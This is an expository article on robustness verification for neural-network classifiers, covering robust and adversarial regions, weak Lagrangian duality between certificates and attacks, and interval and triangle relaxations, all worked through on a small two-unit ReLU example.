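# Inner and outer bounds on the robust region of a classifier, and the duality between them

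## The region where a classifier keeps its label, and what bounds on it mean

A classifier is a function that assigns each input one label from a fixed list, such as a digit to a scan of handwriting. Neural networks label ordinary inputs accurately, but for many trained networks, a change too small for a person to notice can change the label. An input altered in this way is called an adversarial example. Robustness verification is the study of how far an input can move before its label changes. A complete answer would be the region of all inputs that get the same label as the starting one. Researchers usually can't compute this region exactly for a neural network of practical size, so they bound it by proving that some set lies inside it and searching for inputs that lie outside it.

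People want proofs largely because tests have disappointed them. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on provably robust networks, notes that tests cover only the perturbations somebody thought to try, and that many defences looked strong until someone improved the attack. A proof rules out a whole family of attacks at once, an advantage that *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) describes before criticising how people use such proofs. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) considers formal guarantees essential for robots, autonomous systems and other safety-critical uses. Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act (European Commission, *Article 15*) requires high-risk systems to include measures against adversarial examples "where appropriate", but it does not ask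 for proofs. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* lists starting dates of 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system.

### Scores, margins and distances

A network usually arrives at a label through scores. It takes an input x, which is a list of numbers such as pixel brightnesses, and computes one score for each label; the highest score determines the label. Now fix one input, the nominal input, and call its label the nominal label. The margin at any other input x is

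m(x) = (score of the nominal label at x) − (highest score of any other label at x).

The classifier gives an input the same label as the nominal input if the margin there is positive, and a different label if it is negative. Conventions differ on ties, where the margin is exactly zero. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) counts a tie as keeping the label. The stricter convention counts it as losing the label, so a set of inputs is robust if and only if the smallest margin in the set is positive. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) defines robustness this way, which turns a question about infinitely many inputs into a minimisation problem.

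Most of the theory concerns feed-forward networks with rectified linear units (ReLUs). *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of the field, defines each layer of such a network as multiplying its input by a matrix of weights and adding a vector of constants. Every layer except the last then applies ReLU(z) = max(z, 0) to each resulting number z, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The last layer's outputs are the scores. The network is piecewise linear, and the difficulty comes from the number of pieces.

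Three measures of distance between inputs, called norms, are common. The ℓ1 norm adds up the sizes of the changes in all the coordinates, the ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, and the ℓ∞ or max norm is the largest change in any single coordinate. The perturbation ball of radius ε contains every input within distance ε of the nominal input. With two coordinates, the ball is a diamond under the ℓ1 norm, a disc under the ℓ2 norm and a square under the ℓ∞ norm. For an image, a max-norm ball allows every pixel to change by up to ε at the same time.

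With these in place the main objects are short to define. The domain is the set of all inputs under consideration. The robust region is the part of the domain that gets the nominal label, and the adversarial region is the rest. The robustness radius is the distance from the nominal input to the nearest input with another label:

r* = inf { ‖x − x₀‖ : x in the domain, label of x ≠ label of x₀ }.

A certificate is a proof that the label is constant on a stated set. If the set is a ball, its radius is the certified radius.

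The word "adversarial" is slightly misleading here because the definition doesn't refer to the correct label. If the nominal input is a photograph of a dog, then a correctly classified photograph of a cat belongs to the adversarial region. Cullen and colleagues emphasize that a certificate bounds the distance to the nearest class-changing input, and that the certified label may itself be wrong. A classifier that gives every input the same label is certifiably robust everywhere. Brau and colleagues observe that robustness and provability are also separate properties. A heavily trained network may be hard to fool even if there is no practical way to prove it, while a linear classifier's distance to the boundary has a simple formula even if that distance is tiny.

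### An example small enough to solve

Take two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, so that the domain is a square. The nominal input is the centre, (0, 0). The network has two hidden units, which compute ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The nominal label has the constant score 1.5, and the only other label has the sum of the two units as its score. The margin is therefore

m(x) = 1.5 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

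which equals 1.5 at the centre.

Each ReLU is the larger of its argument and zero. The sum of the two is thus the largest of four quantities, one for each way of switching the units on and off: 0, x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂, and (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁. The label survives exactly where all four are below 1.5. Zero always is. The second and third are both below 1.5 when x₁ + |x₂| < 1.5, and the fourth is when x₁ < 0.75. So the robust region is the part of the square where

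x₁ < 0.75 and x₁ + |x₂| < 1.5.

This region is the square with only a strip along its right side missing. Its right boundary is the vertical line x₁ = 0.75 where |x₂| ≤ 0.75. Above and below that, the boundary slants left, reaching x₁ = 0.5 at the top and bottom edges of the square.

The max-norm radius is r* = 0.75. Both conditions hold if each coordinate changes by less than 0.75, and the margin is zero at (0.75, 0).

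We can also get this number by checking the corners of the box. The rival score is a sum of ReLUs, so it is convex (it curves only upwards) and the margin is concave. A concave function on a box takes its smallest value at a corner. On the square of half-width ε around the centre, the margin is 1.5 − 2ε at the two right-hand corners and 1.5 at the two left-hand corners, so the smallest margin is positive exactly when ε < 0.75. Troxell and colleagues use this construction, with more inputs and more units, to make test cases with answers known in advance. The cases can be hard for verifiers because many units are unstable, meaning their input can be positive or negative within the ball. Both units of the small network are unstable in every ball around the centre.

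The radius measures only the distance to the nearest point where the label changes. An input can move left by 1, all the way to the edge of the domain, and keep its label, but a certificate in the form of a centred ball cannot represent this.

### One proof, two bounds

The robust region R and the adversarial region A are complements in the domain D, so every input in D belongs to exactly one of them. If we prove that a set I lies inside R, then no adversarial input is in I, so A lies inside D with I removed. An inner bound on R therefore gives an outer bound on A. Likewise, if we know that every input in a set W is adversarial, then W is an inner bound on A, and D with W removed is an outer bound on R.

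In the example, a proof that the square of half-width 0.5 is robust confines every adversarial input to the frame around that square. Evaluating the network at (1, 0) gives the rival label a score of 2 against 1.5, so this point is adversarial and can be removed from the outer bound on R. Removing one point barely shrinks the outer bound, but the point's distance is more useful because it shows that the robustness radius is at most 1. The radius therefore lies between 0.5 and 1. No certified radius can exceed the distance to a known adversarial example, so the lower bound can't exceed the upper bound, even with better certificates or attacks. The gap is the difference between the best inner and outer values found so far, which here is 0.5.

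Li and colleagues describe attacks and verification as estimates of the same quantity, with attacks giving one that is too high and verification one that is too low. Verification takes much more work, because a certificate has to cover infinitely many inputs, whereas confirming an adversarial example takes one evaluation of the network.

For a network with two hidden units, the regions can be written down, so the bounds are unnecessary. In general, finding the exact set of inputs that a network maps into a given set of outputs is #P-hard, as *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) notes. This means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions are easy to check.

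### Outer in one space, inner in another

Some "outer" bounds in this literature are used to prove robustness, because they enclose the network's outputs rather than the robust region of inputs. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, consider every vector of scores that the network produces on a perturbation ball. They call this set of final-layer activations the adversarial polytope, though it contains harmless outputs as well as harmful ones. Its shape is usually too complicated to search, so they enclose it in a larger convex set. If the nominal label has the highest score at every point of the larger set, it also does at every point of the polytope, so the whole ball keeps its label and is an inner bound on the robust region.

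In the small network, let the ball have max-norm radius 0.3. Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ lie between −0.6 and 0.6, so each hidden unit lies between 0 and 0.6. A crude outer bound treats the units as independent and allows every pair of values in that range. The rival score is then at most 1.2, so the margin is at least 0.3 and the ball is certified.

Some of the allowed pairs never occur. The first unit reaches 0.6 only when both inputs equal 0.3, and then the second unit is 0. No input in the ball therefore produces the pair (0.6, 0.6), and the true maximum of the rival score is 0.6. These extra pairs do not invalidate the proof. A relaxation replaces the network's exact behaviour with a larger set that is easier to work with. Zhao (2026) writes in *From Approximation to Emergence* that an outer relaxation may add fake activations but must never exclude a true one.

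The fictitious points can prevent a proof. At radius 0.5, the same crude bound lets each unit reach 1 and the rival score reach 2, which is above 1.5. The exact calculation shows that this ball is robust, but the crude bound cannot establish it. In *UR4NNV*, Liang, Wu and colleagues (2024) call this the "unknown dilemma", in which the offending point may be a real output or an artefact of the approximation.

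In *Reachable Sets of Classifiers and Regression Models*, Kopetzki and Günnemann (2020) compute inner and outer bounds on the set of outputs a network can produce on a ball of inputs. An inner bound contains only outputs that the network does produce on the ball. If one of them has the wrong label, the ball contains an adversarial input, and the robustness radius is at most the radius of the ball. They point out that an ordinary attack finds a single point of the reachable set. An inner bound on the outputs can therefore refute robustness, while an outer bound can prove it.

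Other methods bound the set of inputs directly, so "inner" and "outer" have their usual meanings. In *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*, Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues (2025) bound the network's output below and above by linear functions of the input. When these functions bound the margin, the inputs where the lower one is positive certainly keep the label, so they form an inner bound on the robust region. The inputs where the upper one is positive form an outer bound. In the example, the two ReLUs add up to at least 2x₁, so the margin is at most 1.5 − 2x₁, and the robust region must lie to the left of x₁ = 0.75.

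### Robust, not robust, undecided

A verifier is a program that takes a network, a nominal input and a perturbation ball, and returns "robust", "not robust" or "undecided". It is sound if it never certifies a false claim, and complete if it decides every case given enough time.

The crude bound on the small network, combined with a few trial inputs, gives a sound method that can return "robust", "not robust" or "undecided". At radius 0.3 the bound proves robustness. At radius 0.8 the bound fails, but the trial input (0.8, 0) gives the rival label a score of 1.6, which shows that the network is not robust. The method is incomplete because at radius 0.5 it returns "undecided" even though no counterexample exists.

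Papers differ in what they mean by "complete" and in how they label results, which can mislead readers. Szász and colleagues call a verifier complete if it answers "true" in every case that is robust. An attack that reports "robust" whenever it finds no adversarial example is complete by that definition, although it is unsound and certifies nothing. For Li and colleagues, completeness means that a failure to verify guarantees that an adversarial example exists. In the competition that Ladner and colleagues report on, the specification given to a tool describes a counterexample, so "unsat" (unsatisfiable) means that the network is robust. Liang and colleagues do the reverse, using "SAT" for a property that holds and "UNSAT" for one that the network violates.

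In practice, even a complete verifier can still return "unknown". Verifying ReLU networks soundly and completely is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the problem, so researchers set a time limit. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) used the verifier α,β-CROWN in its robustness experiments, with a limit of 45 seconds of search per query. About 1% of cases timed out on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 5% on the aircraft-taxiing network TaxiNet. The paper recorded all of these cases as unknown.

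## Weak duality: no certificate can exceed the distance to an adversarial example

When a verifier returns "unknown", the robustness radius lies between the largest certified radius and the distance to the nearest known adversarial example. The first never exceeds the second, whatever the network and however poor the search. The proof takes a few lines for sets of inputs and for distances. It is longer for optimisation problems, but it also provides a way to construct certificates.

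### Sets and distances

As the previous section showed, a certified set and a set of adversarial inputs never intersect, because every certified input has the nominal label and no adversarial input does. This is true regardless of how the classifier computes its labels.

Boyd and Vandenberghe's *Convex Optimization* calls two systems of conditions weak alternatives if at most one has a solution, and strong alternatives if exactly one does. For a given ball, "some input has another label" and "every input has the nominal label" are strong alternatives. If we replace the second statement with "this method proves that every input has the nominal label", the two are only weak alternatives, because the method may fail to find a proof even when the ball is robust.

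Now suppose that the certified set is a ball of radius ρ around the nominal input, and that x is an adversarial input at distance d. If d were at most ρ, then x would lie in the ball and have the nominal label, which contradicts the choice of x. So ρ is smaller than d. This holds for every adversarial input, including those arbitrarily close to the robustness radius r*, and therefore

ρ ≤ r* ≤ d.

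The inequality between distances requires the certified set to be a ball centred on the nominal input. In the two-unit example from the previous section, every point of the square with x₁ ≤ 0.4 keeps its label. This strip reaches max-norm distance 1 from the centre, beyond the robustness radius of 0.75. A certified set of this shape still contains no adversarial input, but the distance to its farthest point is not a lower bound on the robustness radius.

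If a certified radius is larger than the distance to a known adversarial example, at least one of the two results is wrong.

### The attack problem and its multipliers

Fix a radius ε. The attack problem is to find the smallest margin in the ball:

p(ε) = min { m(x) : ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε }.

The margin at any input in the ball is an upper bound on p(ε), and an input with a negative margin is a successful attack. A certificate is a proven positive lower bound on p(ε). A larger ball contains more inputs, so p(ε) cannot increase as ε grows, and the robustness radius is the value of ε at which p(ε) stops being positive.

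Lagrange multipliers give a systematic way to find lower bounds on a minimum. In *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks*, Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues (2018) applied them directly to the attack problem. Their formulation maximises the violation of a property, so it gives upper bounds. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) write the same construction as a minimisation, which fits the margin better.

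The first step is to treat the values inside the network as variables. Let a₀ be the input, let zₖ be the numbers that enter the ReLUs of layer k, and let aₖ be the numbers that leave them. Against one rival label, the margin is a linear function c·a_K + d of the last hidden layer's output. (With several rivals, each gets its own problem.) The attack problem becomes

minimise c·a_K + d
subject to zₖ = Wₖaₖ₋₁ + bₖ and aₖ = ReLU(zₖ) for every layer k, with a₀ in the ball.

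Here Wₖ and bₖ are the weights and constants of layer k. The variables satisfy all these equations exactly when they are the values the network computes on some input in the ball.

Next, remove the equations and charge for breaking them. Each equation gets a multiplier, which acts as a price per unit of violation. Collect the multipliers in vectors μₖ and λₖ and define the Lagrangian

L = c·a_K + d + Σ μₖ·(zₖ − Wₖaₖ₋₁ − bₖ) + Σ λₖ·(aₖ − ReLU(zₖ)).

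For values that the network really computes, every bracket is zero, so L equals the margin whatever the prices are. Finally, let the variables move freely, with a₀ still in the ball and every other variable in an interval that contains its true range, and call the smallest value of L in this larger set g(μ, λ). The true values belong to the larger set, so for every input x in the ball

m(x) = L(true values at x) ≥ g(μ, λ).

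Taking the smallest margin on the left gives g(μ, λ) ≤ p(ε), which is weak duality. If g is positive for some multipliers, the ball is robust.

The bound is useful because g is easy to compute. Without the equations as constraints, L splits into terms that can be minimized separately. Each output aₖ appears in a linear term, whose minimum lies at one end of the interval for aₖ. Each ReLU input appears in a piecewise linear function of one variable with a single kink at zero, so the minimum lies at one end of the interval or at zero. Dvijotham and colleagues stress that the quality of the bound depends heavily on the intervals. They compute initial intervals by interval arithmetic and can tighten them with the same dual method.

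### The bound on the small network

The two-unit network has z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂, and its margin is 1.5 − a₁ − a₂. In the max-norm ball of radius ε around the centre, both z₁ and z₂ lie between −2ε and 2ε. Set both λ multipliers to 1, so that a₁ and a₂ cancel out of the Lagrangian, and give both μ multipliers the same value μ. What remains is

L = 1.5 + (μz₁ − ReLU(z₁)) + (μz₂ − ReLU(z₂)) − 2μx₁.

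With μ = 0, each bracket can fall to −2ε, which gives 1.5 − 4ε, the crude bound from the previous section, where the two units varied independently. With μ = ½, each bracket equals −|z|/2 and can fall only to −ε, and the last term is at least −ε, so the total is 1.5 − 3ε. With μ = 1, each bracket can fall to −2ε, and so can the last term.

| Multiplier μ | Lower bound on the margin | Certifies every radius below |
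|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 − 4ε | 0.375 |
| ½ | 1.5 − 3ε | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1.5 − 6ε | 0.25 |
| (exact minimum) | 1.5 − 2ε | 0.75 |

All three choices give true statements, though some are weak. Picking μ = 1 by mistake makes the certified radius smaller, but it is still correct.

### Any multipliers give a valid certificate

A valid bound doesn't require the best multipliers, but searching for them is still worthwhile because they give the tightest bound. As a function of the multipliers, g is concave even though the attack problem is not convex, so any local maximum is also a global one. *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021) describes how Dvijotham and colleagues maximize g with supergradient steps, a version of gradient ascent that works even where g is not differentiable. They call their method "anytime" because a user can stop it after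 any step and keep a valid bound.

The time limit was 300 seconds for each pair of test image and target label. Over a whole test set, the direction of the two bounds reverses, with attacks giving a lower bound on the share of images that have an adversarial example in the ball and certificates giving an upper bound. For networks with smooth activation functions, the two bounds nearly coincided up to a max-norm radius of about two brightness levels on the usual 0–255 scale.

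Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, chose the multipliers during training. For networks with one hidden layer, they bounded the rival's lead over the correct label by a semidefinite program, a convex optimisation over matrices. Solving this program after every training step would be slow. Its dual has a vector of free variables for each pair of labels, and any value of that vector gives a valid bound. They therefore adjusted the vector by gradient steps together with the network's weights, and the training loss at each step already contained what they needed for a certificate. The program depends on the weights but not on the input, so the same vector serves for every image. Their network for MNIST digits misclassified 4.2% of unaltered test images, and they proved that no attack changing each pixel by at most 0.1 (on a scale from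 0 to 1) could raise the error above 35%.

A certificate of this kind is also easy to share. For the small network at radius 0.4, it consists of the four multipliers 1, 1, ½ and ½, from which anyone can recompute the lower bound of 0.3. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) defines a dual bound certificate for linear constraints as a list of nonnegative fractions. A checker multiplies each inequality by its fraction, adds the results and confirms that the sum implies the claimed bound. A Farkas certificate is a similar list for which the weighted sum is a contradiction, such as 0 ≤ −1, which proves that the system of inequalities has no solution.

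*Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) concludes that the solver need not be trustworthy, as long as a small separate program checks its multipliers exactly. The solver can find them by any means, including approximate arithmetic. The paper also proves that a contradiction in d variables needs at most d + 1 nonzero multipliers, which keeps the lists short.

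Troxell and colleagues' classification of current verifiers includes four kinds of evidence, one of which is the dual certificate. The verifier α,β-CROWN divides the problem into pieces and builds a dual certificate for each.

### Linear classifiers, where the bounds meet

Strong duality means that the best lower bound equals the true minimum. It holds for linear classifiers, and there the robustness radius has a formula. Suppose that the margin against one rival is m(x) = w·x + b, where w is the difference between the two labels' weight vectors. Moving from x₀ to x₀ + δ changes the margin by w·δ. The largest amount by which a move of length 1 can change it is the dual norm of w:

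‖w‖* = max { w·u : ‖u‖ ≤ 1 }.

A move of length at most ε therefore lowers the margin by at most ε‖w‖*, and some move lowers it by exactly that much. The smallest margin in the ball is m(x₀) − ε‖w‖*, which reaches zero at

r* = m(x₀) / ‖w‖*.

The max norm and the ℓ1 norm are duals of each other, and the ℓ2 norm is its own dual. When perturbations are measured in the max norm, the dual norm of the weights is therefore the sum of their absolute values. The best attack in this case moves every coordinate by the same amount, each in the direction that reduces the margin. Raghunathan and colleagues use this attack to show that the linear bound is tight. With several rival classes, the radius is the smallest of the radii for each rival.

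A dual problem stated in distances gives the same answer. The primal problem is to minimise ‖δ‖ subject to w·δ = −m(x₀), which puts x₀ + δ exactly on the boundary. In Boyd and Vandenberghe's dual for this type of problem, the constraint has a multiplier ν with |ν|‖w‖* ≤ 1, and the lower bound on ‖δ‖ is −νm(x₀). This bound is largest at ν = −1/‖w‖*, where it equals the margin divided by the dual norm of w. A smaller |ν| gives a smaller radius that is still valid.

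The formula also solves the two-unit example, because the robust region there has flat sides. The vertical side is given by the condition 0.75 − x₁ > 0, whose left-hand side equals 0.75 at the centre. Its weights are (−1, 0), with ℓ1 norm 1, so the distance is 0.75/1 = 0.75. The upper slanted side is given by 1.5 − x₁ − x₂ > 0, whose left-hand side equals 1.5 at the centre. Its weights are (−1, −1), with ℓ1 norm 2, so the distance is again 1.5/2 = 0.75. The lower slanted side is the mirror image of the upper one and is equally far away. The largest robust square touches the vertical side along its whole right edge and meets the slanted sides at its two right-hand corners. In the ℓ2 norm, the slanted sides are farther away, at 1.5/√2 ≈ 1.06, but the vertical side is still at 0.75, so the radius remains 0.75.

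A given margin certifies a larger radius if the weights are small in the dual norm. In *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025) compress each input with a fixed linear map before classifying it, and show that maps with many zero entries tend to have smaller dual norms and so give larger certified radii. Their certificates are exact when the classifier after the map is linear, but only a bound on its sensitivity is available when it is a nonlinear network.

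"Duality" has four meanings in this literature. It can refer to complements, where an inner bound on the robust region is an outer bound on the adversarial region. It can also refer to Lagrangian duality, which pairs a minimisation over inputs with a maximisation over multipliers, or to dual norms, which measure how strongly weights respond to perturbations of a given size. In research on explanations, it refers to the relation between sets of features that fix the label and sets that can change it, where every set of one kind shares a feature with every set of the other.

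### Nearest neighbours and prototypes

Classifiers that compare distances show how useful the two bounds can be together. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives an input the label of the closest stored training point. *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers* (Wang, Liu et al., 2019) computes the exact ℓ2 robustness radius of this classifier. To change label, an input x must move closer to some point xⱼ with a different label than to every point xᵢ with the nominal label. For a given xⱼ, this means ‖x − xⱼ‖² ≤ ‖x − xᵢ‖² for every xᵢ. The quadratic terms in x cancel, so each inequality is linear and finding the shortest move that satisfies them all is a convex problem.

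Each rival point has one such problem, and the smallest solution is the robustness radius. Any move that satisfies the constraints for one rival is an attack, while a certificate can be computed from any set of nonnegative multipliers, with one list per rival. The size of the smallest attack equals the largest certified radius.

If only one multiplier for a given rival is nonzero, its best value has a formula, and the resulting bound is

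(‖x₀ − xⱼ‖² − ‖x₀ − xᵢ‖²) / (2‖xⱼ − xᵢ‖)

whenever this is positive. It is the distance from the nominal input to the plane halfway between xᵢ and xⱼ, which is again a margin divided by a dual norm. Wang and colleagues use these cheap bounds to skip work. Once they have an attack at distance d, they can discard every rival whose lower bound exceeds d, because solving its problem could not produce a closer attack. A commercial solver needed 20 seconds for one rival's problem with 6,000 points, while their method finished all of the problems in 3 seconds. Part of the saving comes from the multipliers themselves. In 100 problems from MNIST, about 50 of some 7,600 multipliers were nonzero on average.

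*Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) extends this to classifiers that learn a smaller set of reference points, called prototypes. The method drops a rival as soon as its dual value exceeds the best known upper bound. On the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, it had to solve about 1.5 optimisation problems per image, out of a possible 1,152. Computing the exact radius took 0.25 to 1.3 seconds per image across the paper's two datasets and three norms.

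The exact values also show how much a weak certificate can understate robustness. For one existing prototype classifier on MNIST, an earlier method had certified 34.4% of test images at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58. Voráček and Hein's exact calculation put the share at 67.1%. For their own classifier, the quick lower bound averaged 1.96 and the exact radius averaged 1.99. The quick bound is this close partly because it accounts for pixel values having to stay between 0 and 1. A bound that ignores this limit averages only 1.86.

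The problem is convex when the classifier compares ℓ2 distances, but Voráček and Hein prove that computing the exact radius is NP-hard for most combinations in which it compares ℓ1 or max-norm distances. They also certify a classifier that compares images in the feature space of a fixed neural network, where the images lie on spheres. Because spheres are not convex, the dual bound may fall short of the exact radius, but it is still valid and certifies far more than a bound computed without the sphere constraint.

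### Why a gap can remain for ReLU networks

Boyd and Vandenberghe note that weak duality holds for every problem, convex or not, while strong duality usually needs convexity. Slater's condition, a standard sufficient condition for strong duality, requires a convex problem with a point that satisfies all the inequalities strictly. The attack problem for a ReLU network does not meet this condition because it is not convex. A set is convex if it contains the whole segment between any two of its points. The pairs (z, a) = (−1, 0) and (1, 1) both satisfy a = ReLU(z), but their midpoint (0, 0.5) does not, because ReLU(0) is 0.

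In the two-unit example, this shows that no choice of multipliers can certify the ball of radius 0.5, although the true smallest margin there is 0.5. Consider four cases, all with the input at (0.5, 0) and both unit outputs at 0.75. Both ReLU inputs are 1 in three of the cases and −1 in the fourth. The network never produces any of these combinations, but the ReLU inputs average 0.5, as its first layer requires, and their ReLU values average 0.75, which matches the unit outputs. The penalties therefore cancel over the four cases for any multipliers, and the average value of L is 1.5 − 0.75 − 0.75 = 0. Since g is at most L in every case, it is at most this average, 0.

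If the constraints were convex, the average of allowed points would also be allowed, and no fictitious case could lower the bound below the true minimum. The multipliers are fixed weights, so a violation in one direction can offset a violation in the other. The problem disappears if every unit is stable, because every ReLU is then linear on its interval and the dual bound is exact. In the example, both units are unstable, and the best multipliers certify only radii below 0.5, although the true radius is 0.75.

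Complexity theory gives a more general reason to expect gaps. Dvijotham and colleagues prove that the attack problem is NP-hard, while its dual is a convex problem that standard methods solve efficiently. If the two always had the same value, solving the dual would solve an NP-hard problem efficiently. They also prove that an attack can find the minimum for a network with one hidden layer and a smooth activation function, on a sufficiently small ℓ2 ball. This result does not cover ReLU, whose slope jumps at zero, and they acknowledge that its assumptions exclude most practical situations.

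A gap can also depend on how the problem is formulated. Boyd and Vandenberghe point out that equivalent formulations can have very different duals. Treating the small network unit by unit gives a bound of 0.5, whereas treating its margin as the smallest of four linear functions gives the exact distance of 0.75, because each function is a linear classifier. However, the number of functions can double with every unit added, so two units need four functions and a hidden layer of 100 could need 2¹⁰⁰.

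## Inner bounds: certificates from relaxing the network

A layer with 100 units has too many linear pieces to list, so practical certificates usually treat a network one unit or one layer at a time. They compute a lower bound on p(ε), the smallest margin in the ball of radius ε. The methods differ mainly in how much of the relations between units they keep, and keeping more tends to take more computation.

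### Interval propagation

The cheapest relaxation gives every unit a lower and an upper limit and passes these limits forward through the network. Suppose that the values entering a linear layer lie between the vectors l and u. Split the weight matrix W into W⁺, which keeps the positive entries, and W⁻, which keeps the negative ones, with zeros elsewhere. The layer's outputs then lie between

W⁺l + W⁻u + b and W⁺u + W⁻l + b,

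because a positive weight contributes least at the lower limit and a negative weight contributes least at the upper limit. ReLU never decreases, so applying it to the two limits gives the limits for the unit's output.

Interval propagation on the two-unit network gives a margin of at least 1.5 − 4ε, the crude bound from the previous sections. This bound certifies every radius below 0.375.

The loss comes from treating the two units as independent. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) illustrates the problem with the same two sums and no ReLU. The sums add up to 2x₁, which ranges from −2 to 2 when the inputs range from −1 to 1, but adding their intervals gives −4 to 4. In a deep network such errors compound, and the limits can widen exponentially with the number of layers.

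The advantage of interval limits is speed, since they take only two forward passes to compute (*Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, 2019). *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) found that the limits can be quite weak for networks in general but become tight when training adapts the network to them.

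### The triangle relaxation

Interval propagation records that a unit's output lies between 0 and u, but not that the output is small whenever the input is. Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, kept part of this relation. For a unit whose input z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, the output a satisfies

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, and a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

In the (z, a) plane, these inequalities describe a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), which is the smallest convex set that contains the ReLU's graph on [l, u]. A stable unit needs no triangle because it is linear throughout the ball.

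If we replace every unstable ReLU in the attack problem with its triangle relaxation, all the constraints for a max-norm ball are linear. The result is a linear program, which standard solvers can minimise exactly. Its minimum is a lower bound on p(ε).

In the example, l = −2ε and u = 2ε, so the slanted side of each triangle is a ≤ z/2 + ε. Adding the two inequalities makes x₂ cancel:

a₁ + a₂ ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 2ε = x₁ + 2ε ≤ 3ε.

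The margin is at least 1.5 − 3ε, which certifies every radius below 0.5. All of the improvement over intervals comes from the cancellation. The remaining error comes from the slanted sides, which allow an output of ε at z = 0, where the true output is 0.

The Lagrangian with μ = ½ gave the same bound in the previous section. Salman and colleagues prove that this agreement holds for ReLU networks in general. Given the same limits on the hidden units, the best multipliers for the original attack problem give a bound equal to the minimum of the linear program with triangles. Therefore, no method that relaxes one ReLU at a time can give a tighter bound from those limits.

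Solving the program takes a lot of computation because it has variables for every unit in the network, and each rival label needs its own program. The triangles also need values for l and u, and finding the best ones takes two more programs for every hidden unit. Salman and colleagues point out that a practical network could require millions of these subproblems. Their experiments, on networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, used more than 22 CPU-years.

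### A certificate from one backward pass

As before, any feasible solution of the dual program is enough for a certificate. Wong and Kolter showed that the dual of the triangle program can be written as a network almost identical to the one backpropagation uses to compute gradients, so a single backward pass can replace the solver.

The pass starts from the margin, written as a linear function of the last hidden layer's outputs, and works towards the input. At each ReLU it replaces the output a with a linear function of the input z, chosen so that the result stays below the margin:

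- If the unit is off throughout the ball, a becomes 0. If it is on throughout, a becomes z.
- If the unit is unstable and its coefficient is negative, a large output lowers the margin. The pass therefore uses the upper line, u(z − l)/(u − l).
- If the unit is unstable and its coefficient is positive, a small output lowers the margin. The pass uses a lower line αz, where α can be any number from 0 to 1.

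Substituting the weights and constants of the preceding linear layer then expresses everything in terms of the layer before. At the input, the pass has produced a vector w and a number C such that m(x) ≥ w·x + C for every x in the ball. The smallest value of this linear function on the ball is

w·x₀ + C − ε‖w‖*,

by the same reasoning that gave the radius of a linear classifier.

For the two-unit network, the backward pass starts with 1.5 − a₁ − a₂. Both coefficients are −1, so we replace each unit with its upper line, z/2 + ε. This gives 1.5 − 2ε − (z₁ + z₂)/2, and substituting the first layer gives 1.5 − 2ε − x₁. The minimum over the ball is 1.5 − 3ε, the same as for the linear program. In larger networks the backward pass often gives a weaker bound than the program, because it uses only one line for each unit.

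Wong and Kolter fixed the α of each unstable unit at u/(u − l), the slope of the upper line, rather than optimising it. Each unstable unit then multiplies its coefficient by the same factor whether the coefficient is positive or negative, so the whole backward pass is linear.

### How the limits on hidden units feed later layers

The backward pass needs the limits l and u for every unstable unit. They come from applying the same procedure to each unit's input instead of the margin. The limits for the first hidden layer follow directly from the ball. They determine the lines for that layer's ReLUs, which give the limits for the second layer, and so on until the output.

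Errors in these limits carry forward to later layers, as adding a layer to the example shows. Let a third unit compute v = ReLU(a₁ + a₂ − 1), and let the margin be 0.5 − v. The robust region does not change, since the margin is still positive exactly where a₁ + a₂ < 1.5.

For the ball of radius 0.45, intervals put the third unit's input between −1 and 0.8, and the backward pass lowers the upper limit to 3 × 0.45 − 1 = 0.35. With the interval limit of 0.8, the upper line is v ≤ (0.8/1.8)(a₁ + a₂). The sum a₁ + a₂ is at most 1.35, so this line allows v to reach 0.6 and the proof fails. The tighter upper limit keeps v at or below 0.35, so the margin is at least 0.15.

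| Limits for the third unit | Final bound on the margin | Value at radius 0.45 | Certifies every radius below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | Intervals | −0.3 | 0.375 |
| Intervals | Backward pass | −0.1 | 0.417 |
| Backward pass | Backward pass | 0.15 | 0.5 |

Tighter limits can also show that a unit is stable. At radius 0.3, intervals give an upper limit of 0.2 on the third unit's input, but the backward pass lowers it to −0.1. The unit is therefore off throughout the ball, and the margin is exactly 0.5.

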